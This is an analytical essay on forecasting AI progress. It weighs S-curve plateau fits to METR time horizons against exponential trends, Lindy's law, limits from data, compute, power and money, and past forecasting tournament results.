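To measure the uncertainty in S-curve fits, the forecaster Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data (Modis 1994, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*). They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten. But someone looking for a future plateau can't know whether the data cover half of the curve without already knowing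 the ceiling. METR's time horizon estimates also have errors far larger than 10%.

The errors also tend to be underestimates. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs level the curve off as early and as low as possible, and that noisy data make this worse. To compensate, Modis runs several fits that weight the data differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though Modis notes that this was within the expected error.

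### Epidemics

Epidemics are a good test of the method because they level off and health authorities count the cases every day. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's case counts up to 29 March 2020. The model matched those counts well, but its 95% range for the future included both a curve that flattened and one that kept growing exponentially. It gave only a 26% chance that active cases would peak because of the lockdown.

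Active cases peaked around 18 April, so the first month of data could reveal little about an event less than three weeks away. The 26% may still have been reasonable, because events with a one-in-four chance happen often and Spain closed all non-essential businesses the day after the data ended.

Growth had already slowed visibly by 29 March, but Castro and colleagues showed that a slowdown can mean either that cases are heading for a peak or that they are moving from fast to slower exponential growth. With the typical values they fitted to Spain, the doubling time lengthens from under two days to about a month, and cases then keep doubling at the slower pace until the disease starts to run out of people to infect. A forecaster who sees AI progress slow would face the same ambiguity.

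Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues also used their model to generate noise-free case counts for an epidemic that the lockdown fails to control. When they fitted the model to the growing phase of that epidemic, a wide range of futures still fitted the data, with a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed.

Researchers usually recognise a turning point some time after it happens. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a curve to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could identify each of three turning points only five to ten days late. With data up to 25 May, the day after one of these turning points, the estimated ceiling was 223 cases (range 200 to 247). Four days later the estimate was 271, and by early June it had settled at about 249, just outside the original range.

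### An inflection point in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues published an S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons for the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025. METR had found that an S-curve would put the inflection point far in the future.

Only three of the 15 models came out after 6 June 2025: Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve also implies a low ceiling, not much above five hours. Its typical error was about five minutes, so it must have passed close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. It was lower than that at its inflection point in June, and a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at that point.

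The formula for Ge and colleagues' two-part model, which combines the underlying language model with its reasoning training, is

$$h = \gamma_1 B\,(1 + \gamma_2 R)$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, and $B$ (base) and $R$ (reasoning) are S-curves that rise from 0 to 1 over time. $R$ applies only to models with reasoning training, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each curve contributes. In the fitted model, $B$ reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and $R$ would reach its own on 6 June 2026.

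In the single S-curve fit, growth had been slowing for eight months when the paper came out, while the two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

To support the idea that separate technologies can add up to exponential growth, Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified case. Suppose that capability is the product of $k$ S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a time $\alpha$ apart:

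$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

Before the first inflection point, $f$ grows like $e^{kx}$. After the last one, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it keeps growing, roughly as

$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\Big)^2\right)$$

The reason is easier to see from the growth rate, which is the slope of $\ln f$:

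$$\frac{d}{dx}\ln f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1 - \sigma(x - i\alpha)\big)$$

Each technology adds about 1 to the growth rate while it is young and about 0 once it has matured. With three technologies, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and then to nearly 0. The total keeps multiplying until the last technology matures.

This result is useful because it shows how a smooth trend could hide a series of technologies that each levelled off. But in the theorem the growth rate can only fall, whereas the growth in METR's horizons seems to have sped up. Epoch AI thought that reasoning models were driving the acceleration it found, which supports Ge and colleagues' view that reasoning was a separate source of growth. Their two-part model does allow growth to speed up, because reasoning adds nothing until somebody invents it.

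Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their plateau comes from assuming that no breakthrough as large as reasoning will follow. Modis has a good answer to forecasters who treat new inventions as exceptions to a trend. Marketers used to ask him what would happen to a sales forecast if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He would ask how often competitors had done so during the period covered by the data, and the answer was always "many times", so the trend already included the effect of new products. Similarly, AI researchers invented reasoning models during the period that METR's data cover, so anyone who extrapolates METR's trend is already assuming that breakthroughs will continue. Ge and colleagues make much the same observation but see no guarantee that breakthroughs will continue.

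### Why the S-curve fitted so well

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the curve and METR's estimates. Since the horizons go up to only a few hours, the errors must be in squared minutes, and their square roots give a typical miss:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
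| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve appears to fit clearly best, but the comparison favored it in several ways. An S-curve with a very high ceiling is nearly an exponential, so the best S-curve can never fit worse than the best exponential if both are judged in the same way. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to test the curves on models left out of the fitting.

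The curves were also fitted to different targets. The single S-curve was fitted to minimise the squared error in minutes, which is what the table measures. METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. The two-part models were fitted to the results on individual tasks.

The two-part model with exponentials, in the last row, turns into a single exponential if $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly. Instead, its error is more than eight times as large, even though it is the more flexible model. The differences in the table therefore mostly reflect what each curve was fitted to.

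Measuring error in squared minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 10% error on GPT-5 is about 14 minutes, which adds 188 to the total before averaging. Predicting a horizon of zero for a model whose true horizon was five minutes would add only 25. The single S-curve could therefore miss most of the growth between 2019 and 2023 with little increase in total error. Its shape depended mainly on the last year or so, when the horizons in minutes happened to lie close to a straight line. The fit placed those horizons in the middle of the S-curve because that part is nearly straight.

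Ge and colleagues admit that comparing the errors is unfair, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. But elsewhere they conclude that the increase "is not exponential" but levelling off or possibly linear. A later version, *Position*, prepared for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, keeps the claim that the inflection point has passed and adds a call for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts. The title, originally a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially, is now a statement that they are not.

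### What the next models did

The first evidence against the single S-curve predates the paper. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the paper's 15 models. That estimate was already near the curve's ceiling, but it was too uncertain to rule the curve out.

On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. It put the model's horizon at about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in its fitting method in early March. Even the low end of the 95% confidence interval that Cotra gives, 5.3 hours, was about as high as the curve's ceiling could be. This comparison slightly overstates the curve's error, because METR (2026) had changed its collection of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts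 it at seven or eight hours. Opus 4.6 was probably above that too, but its confidence interval no longer rules out that ceiling.

By November there was little doubt that horizons had passed the adjusted ceiling. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, such tasks are about five times as long as the ceiling.

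The two-part model held up longer because it predicted exponential growth until July. At its inflection point in June 2026, $R$ is at half its maximum and $B$ is above half of its own, so the horizon can grow by less than a factor of four after that. METR's old trend of doubling every seven months, starting from GPT-5, gives about seven hours for July 2026, or about 10 hours after adjusting for the new tasks. The two-part model must therefore level off below roughly 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra is already at about that level, so under this model either growth must stop almost immediately or a further technology must have arrived.

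Defenders of the model could say that a breakthrough occurred. But unless they specify in advance what would count as one, they can explain any amount of further growth this way.

Ge and colleagues were right that the exponential forecasts were fragile, but METR's old trend turned out to be too slow rather than too fast, and the S-curve was much further off. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 gives about 16 hours for November 2026 on the adjusted scale, less than half a working week.

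### Forecasting the same plateau every year

Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gives Ge and colleagues first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" (a sigmoid is an S-curve). Second place goes to the solar power forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*. Auke Hoekstra plotted successive editions against what happened and found that the forecasters repeatedly expected the amount of new solar power to level off or even fall, while it kept growing at about the same rate.

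Updating the starting figure each year doesn't correct this kind of mistake. Suppose that annual installations grow by 25% a year and a forecaster always expects them to stay level. The forecast is 20% too low after one year and 67% too low after five. The next year's forecast starts from a higher figure but is too low by the same percentages.

The United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates rank third. The UN's demographers have repeatedly expected the decline to slow, but the rates have kept falling at a constant pace. Demographers have good reason to expect the rates to level off, since a birth rate can't fall below zero, but they still have to work out when that will happen. Alexander thinks South Korea's rate may have flattened in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile were still falling.

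Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often plateau forecasts fail. The same essay includes a plateau that did arrive. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, such as propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. Then the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation, and a forecast that simply extended the trend would have been badly wrong. Modis describes the same pattern of successive S-curves, as does Ge and colleagues' theorem.

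### Lasting as long again

When nobody understands why a trend is continuing, Alexander suggests that forecasters use Lindy's law and expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the forecaster has come across the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose that it has lasted $a$ years so far and will last $T$ years in total. The fraction that has passed, $a/T$, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last more than another $t$ years if $T$ is greater than $a + t$, which is the same as $a/T$ being less than $a/(a+t)$. So

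$$P(\text{more than } t \text{ years left}) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

When $t$ equals $a$, this probability is one half. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is therefore $1 - 7/9$, or 22%.

That leaves a 78% chance of at least two more years. If horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years. So the fact that exponential growth has to end eventually is a weak reason to doubt that AI will soon reach a certain level.

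The rule is very vague, however. For a seven-year trend, its 90% range for the time remaining is about four months to 133 years. Alexander also says both that a trend continues "on average" for as long again and that this is the median, but the two are different. The formula gives a median of seven more years, while the average it implies is infinite, because extremely long trends, though unlikely, add to it without limit. A version of the rule in which the average is seven years gives the trend a chance of $1 - (7/9)^2$, or about 40%, of ending within two years.

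People don't usually come across trends at random moments, either. Far more people were asking about AI progress in 2026 than in 2019, because it had become more conspicuous. If interest keeps growing until the trend ends, most people who ask how long the trend will last will ask near its end, and the rule will lead most of them to overestimate how long it will continue.

The choice of start date can change the answer completely. Here is the same calculation for May 2026, when Alexander was writing:

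| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 3% |
| Alexander's alternative, 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| Usual start of the scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 | 54% |

None of these dates is obviously wrong. Alexander's rule is about how long a trend lasts before it changes shape, and speeding up counts as a change. If growth accelerated when reasoning models arrived, the current trend is less than two years old (the table's last row), and the rule gives it slightly worse than even odds of lasting two more. The acceleration that counts against Ge and colleagues' S-curve also weakens the case for expecting the new pace to last.

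The rule does reasonably well on Spain's epidemic. On 29 March 2020 the official regional case records went back 30 days, so the rule would have given a median of 30 more days of growth. The peak came 20 days later. One example is weak evidence, and counting from the first infection would have given a different answer. AI hasn't been much of a test yet, because the rule gave the seven-year trend a 93% chance of lasting through the six months after Alexander's essay.

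Alexander offers the rule only as a fallback for people who know nothing about the process, but it is a useful check on anyone who expects a trend to stop this year for no particular reason. Under the rule, a trend that has lasted ten years has about a 9% chance of ending in the next year. A forecaster who puts the chance much higher should be able to explain why.

### Finding the ceiling some other way

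A forecaster who already knows the ceiling is in a much better position. Rearranging the logistic formula gives the inflection point from the ceiling, the growth rate and a single measurement $y$ at time $t$:

$$t_0 = t + \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{K}{y} - 1\right)$$

The measurement of 7.5 after three periods could hardly, on its own, distinguish the curve with a ceiling of 100 from unlimited growth. But if the forecaster knows that the ceiling is 100 and that the quantity at first doubled every period, the formula gives an inflection point at 6.6 periods, which is correct. An error in the ceiling shifts the estimate only slightly. If the true ceiling is 200, the inflection point comes about one period later.

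Knowledge about the turning point helps in the same way. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil, found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and they become much scarcer in Brazil from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. Curve fitting could not have extracted this information from the early case counts, and using it to fix the turning point at a plausible date also stabilized the estimates.

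The airspeed record was predictable for similar reasons, even before the curve bent. Alexander argues that a good engineer could have calculated roughly how fast the last generation of engines could go, and a good economist could have worked out that no country would pay for faster engines.

Modis thinks an S-curve is appropriate when something that multiplies competes for a limited resource, as when a new product fills its market. An epidemic fits that description because it runs out of people to infect. A forecaster who expects AI to plateau has to identify what will run out, estimate how much is left and how fast developers are using it up, and explain why they won't find a substitute.

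## Plateaus predicted from a scarce resource

Training text was the first AI input whose exhaustion date researchers worked out in detail. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, predicted that developers would use up high-quality language data before 2026, low-quality language data between 2030 and 2050, and image data between 2030 and 2060. They thought this might slow AI progress.

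A forecaster predicts this kind of plateau by picking an input that progress depends on, estimating how much of it exists, and projecting how fast developers will use it. This gives the year when they will need more than there is. The forecaster also has to assume that nothing will replace the input. Villalobos and colleagues called their own version of that assumption unrealistic because it ruled out any major innovation in using data efficiently.

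In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and stayed below that level for more than 40 years. Hubbert did not foresee that companies would learn to extract oil from shale, which pushed production past the old record in 2018. Anyone who had counted on such a substitute in 1970 would have waited decades for it.

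### Counting the text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, rewritten in 2024) that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They based this on about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, about 7,000 bytes of plain text on a typical page, and about four bytes per token, allowing for the uncertainty in each figure.

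They judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of that text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. But a model can learn from the same text more than once, and they assumed that repetition could make a dataset worth up to five times its size. The two adjustments roughly cancel, leaving about 400 trillion usable tokens. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Will we run out of data?*, gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

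If $S$ is the usable stock, $D$ is the size of today's largest datasets and $G$ is the factor by which they grow each year, developers reach the end of the stock after

$$t = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln G}$$

years. (This ignores growth in the stock itself, which Villalobos and colleagues put at no more than 10% a year.) In 2024 the largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. With a stock of 400 trillion, $t$ is 4.2 years, which points to 2028. That is also the median date from the full calculation, which gave a range of 2026 to 2032.

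| Usable stock, in trillions of tokens | Years left if use grows 2.4-fold a year | Years left if use grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| 400 | 4.2 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| 4,000 | 6.8 | 14.8 |

At the faster rate of 2.4-fold growth a year, a stock ten times as large lasts only 2.6 years longer. The forecast therefore doesn't depend much on the size of the web, which is hard to measure. Adding all the images and video on the web, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate at the equivalent of 1,650 trillion tokens, would delay the forecast date by less than two years. But the date would change a lot if developers found ways to improve their models without using ever more text.

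The first forecast had already moved for a similar reason. By 2024 researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-curated collections, so developers depended less on the small supply of obviously good writing.

### Text in 2026

The revised forecast can't be scored yet because its range, 2026 to 2032, has only just begun. Some leading researchers say the supply of high-quality text has already run out, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The obvious substitute is synthetic data, which AI systems write. The *AI Index Report* found no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Mixing synthetic and human text sometimes makes training five to ten times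 faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text alone. Synthetic data has worked better in the later stages of training.

Developers have also had some success with choosing their text more carefully. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than xAI's Grok 4, and describes the two as comparable on several benchmarks. That description is generous, because on the mathematics competition Stanford HAI uses as an illustration, Olmo scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, which means Olmo made three times as many errors. Its score is still impressive for a model of that size.

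Outsiders can't check how close the leading companies are to the limit, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the sizes of their datasets. But they can make a rough estimate from the computing used. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a standard recipe, which DeepMind published in March 2022 with its Chinchilla model, uses about 20 tokens per parameter. If $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, then

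$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \cdot \frac{D}{20} \cdot D = 0.3\,D^2$$

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with under $10^{26}$ operations. By this formula, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens. Companies often train smaller models on more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Even at 100 tokens per parameter, that run would need about 41 trillion tokens, far below the estimated stock of 300 or 400 trillion. The best text may still be scarce, but these models probably didn't come close to using up the web.

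### Equal gains at multiplied cost

The formula also shows that doubling the text takes four times the computing, and the benefit of each doubling is modest. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a small power of the computing used to train it:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times the computing reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the computing. But a small reduction in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. *Scaling AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that small technical gains in general may unlock useful capabilities that justify more investment, or risky ones that call for precautions.

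Over the range that matters to a forecaster, returns are roughly logarithmic, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computing by the same factor. Suppose that every fourfold increase adds one unit of capability. One developer multiplies its computing by four each year, and another adds the same amount each year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, fourfold growth | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
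| Capability gained | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Computing, equal additions | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Capability gained | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

Both developers gain one unit in the first year. In the fifth year the first still gains a full unit, while the second gains only 0.15 even though it adds as much computing as before. Progress from computing alone stays steady only while spending on computing grows exponentially. If spending still rises but stops accelerating, capability starts to level off.

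Whether these returns count as disappointing depends on the scale used. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that people who say AI is "hitting the wall" need a scale with equal steps, and that no such scale exists.

### Chips, electricity and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) examined whether electricity, chips, data or the unavoidable delays inside very large training runs would limit scaling first. Its researchers concluded that a run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and they expected electricity and chips to be the tightest limits. Data, including images, video and audio, would allow runs of between $6 \times 10^{28}$ and $2 \times 10^{32}$ operations, so it would run short first only near the bottom of that range.

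According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. The chips also need power. Stanford HAI put the capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, almost enough for New York state at peak demand. Leading chips do about ten times as much computing per watt as they did a decade ago, an improvement of about 26% a year. If both trends continue, the demand for power will double every year and reach about 950 gigawatts by the end of 2030, roughly thirty times New York state's peak demand.

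Utilities and builders would have great difficulty keeping up with that, and local opposition makes it harder. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*.

Money may run out even sooner. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Four more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's annual spending to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of the current American economy. No company will spend that much, so this growth has to slow before 2030, probably well before.

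These calculations show that exponential growth in one input will end within a few years. To predict when capability will plateau, a forecaster still has to work out how much AI progress depends on that input.

### Four announced walls

In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus, that the scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, unlike the law of gravity, and that they described how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. Both points were reasonable, but scaling still worked. GPT-4, which came out a year later, used about 70 times as much computing as GPT-3 by Epoch AI's estimates and was much more capable. Developers had also been using their computing inefficiently. In the same month as Marcus's article, DeepMind showed that Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed an earlier model that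 was four times its size and took about the same amount of computing, because Chinchilla had trained on more than four times as much text.

On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Two days later, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. These reports were largely right about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at a very high price, and withdrew it from its API within months.

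Overall progress was speeding up at the time, though, so people who treated the news about pretraining as news about AI in general had the direction of the change wrong. OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems at length, so the model could get better answers by using more computing on each question. In December OpenAI announced a much stronger successor, o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024.

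GPT-5 brought similar disappointment in August 2025. Many users had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and in the New Yorker the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether AI might not get much better than this. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because the company got more from reinforcement learning, so the release was not a test of scaling. Users had also already seen much of the improvement in the models that OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR's measurements showed no break in the trend, and Claude Opus 4.5, released three months later, had a time horizon more than twice as long as GPT-5's.

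The fourth announcement came from AI100, a Stanford study in which a panel of experts assesses the state of AI every five years. In November 2026 the panel wrote that scaling had driven the main advances of the previous five years but was now running into data and compute constraints (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Constantin says that new high-quality data is running short and that the computing for frontier models costs too much.

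The panel did not forecast a plateau, despite the headline about scaling "running out of road". It expected developers to turn to better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, and wrote that if the current pace continued, the next five years would be as surprising as the last five. The panel had reason to be careful about limits. In a talk that month, its chair, Michael Wooldridge, looked back at the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why even insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026).

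Reports of a computing shortage also need some care, because companies were buying more computing than ever. Longer reasoning doesn't avoid the cost of computing either. When OpenAI announced o1, its charts showed accuracy rising roughly with the logarithm of the computing spent on each answer, so reasoning has logarithmic returns too, and users pay for that computing again with every question.

### If computing stops growing

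The substitutes might run into limits too. Reinforcement learning started from a very small base, so companies could expand it much faster than their total computing. If it takes up 1% of a company's training budget and grows tenfold a year, it will be as large as the whole original budget in two years. After that it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Josh You of Epoch AI made this argument in May 2025 and thought the growth of reasoning training might slow to the growth rate of total computing as early as 2026.

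Progress in algorithms may also depend on growth in computing. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need computing, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some improvements also help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that most of the efficiency gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computing, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The best current case for a plateau is therefore that reinforcement learning, algorithms and ordinary scaling could all slow down together if spending stops growing around 2029.

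The best reply is that recent progress has needed surprisingly little growth in the size of training runs. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, as Epoch AI's study of 2030 projected, they would have reached about $2 \times 10^{27}$ operations by mid-2026. Anthropic used less than a twentieth of that for most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan concludes that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress.

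Those runs did not strain the company's budget either. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 40% of that speed and $2 an hour, a run of $10^{26}$ operations costs about $140 million, less than half a percent of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year. Most of the money must go to experiments and running models for customers. A company short of computing could protect its most important training runs for years by cutting back elsewhere, though it would lose revenue or research.

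Outside estimates of algorithmic progress are consistent with Kaplan's account. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in their paper on the ECI that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress. In estimates like these, algorithmic progress tends to include any gain that computing doesn't explain, including gains from better data.

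A short calculation shows how much is at stake. If computing grows by a factor of $g$ each year and efficiency by a factor of $f$, logarithmic returns make the yearly gain in capability proportional to

$$\ln g + \ln f$$

With fourfold growth in computing and sixfold growth in efficiency, the sum of the natural logarithms is $1.39 + 1.79 = 3.18$. Suppose companies can no longer add power or raise their spending, and get only 26% more computing each year by replacing old chips with better ones. The first term then drops to 0.23. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, progress continues at 64% of its former pace. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the growth in computing, overall progress falls to 17% of its former pace.

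Scaling by these percentages would lengthen the recent doubling time for time horizons from 3.6 months to a little under six months in the first case and about 22 months in the second. Most people would call the second case a plateau, at least for a year or two, but horizons would still grow more than eightfold in six years.

The main disagreement is therefore about whether algorithms can keep improving without more and more computing for experiments. Nobody knows, because researchers have had more computing every year since the current era of AI began. Kaplan's figures make it hard to believe that progress depends mainly on larger training runs, but Anthropic has never had to work with a fixed amount of computing, so they don't show that progress would continue if total computing stopped growing. AI systems could do more of the research themselves, which might make up for some of the shortage.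 On the present evidence, a marked slowdown around 2030 is plausible, and a halt in the next year or two caused by a lack of text or computing is unlikely.

### Signs of a shortage

Prices usually react first to scarcity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that prices had risen for direct inputs to data centres such as memory chips. That alone shows only that demand is growing faster than supply, which can happen even when supply is growing quickly. If prices keep rising while the growth in computing sold falls well below 2.5-fold a year, manufacturers or power companies probably can't keep up with demand. If growth slows and prices fall, buyers are more likely to be running out of money or losing interest. The AI100 panel's remark that "AI is not yet paying its way" is a reason to take that second possibility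 seriously.

A shortage can also affect one company and not another. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI needs a coming generation of Nvidia hardware before it can offer models of the next size to all its users, while Google and Anthropic can do so earlier with Google's chips. An input is probably a binding constraint if companies with plenty of it keep improving while those without it fall behind, and probably isn't if they all improve at the same rate.

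The most useful number to track is the amount of computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If it keeps falling about sixfold a year after spending levels off, the pessimists are wrong about algorithms. If the decline slows within a year or so of the slowdown in spending, they are probably right, and forecasters should lengthen their doubling times without waiting for benchmark scores to flatten.

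## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

A single forecast can miss through bad luck, as Cotra's for 2026 may have. To find out whether forecasters generally underestimate or overestimate AI progress, researchers have to collect many forecasts in advance and score all of them, including those that would otherwise be forgotten.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They forecast the answers to 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds in team discussions. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared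 them with the forecasts.

Four of those questions were about how well AI would do on tests. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
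| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives odds of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but this overstates their error because it treats the four results as independent. Better language models contributed to all four, so anyone who underestimated the models would miss all four questions for the same reason. Both groups therefore made one large mistake, and the superforecasters were more confident in it. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

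The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

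Accuracy also had almost no correlation with how much risk participants saw in AI and other threats by 2100, so these results aren't evidence that people who worry about AI are better or worse forecasters than people who don't.

### Two forecasts that need no expertise

The institute also scored two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Across the resolved questions, individual participants failed to beat either.

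Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Suppose a tournament has 20 questions about independent events, each with a true probability of 2%. A no-change forecast gives every event a probability of zero. The chance that none of them happens is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, and in that case the no-change forecast gets a perfect score. A forecaster who knew the true odds and answered 2% every time would score worse. The no-change forecast does worse only when at least one of the events happens, and a tournament that covers only a few years may not include one.

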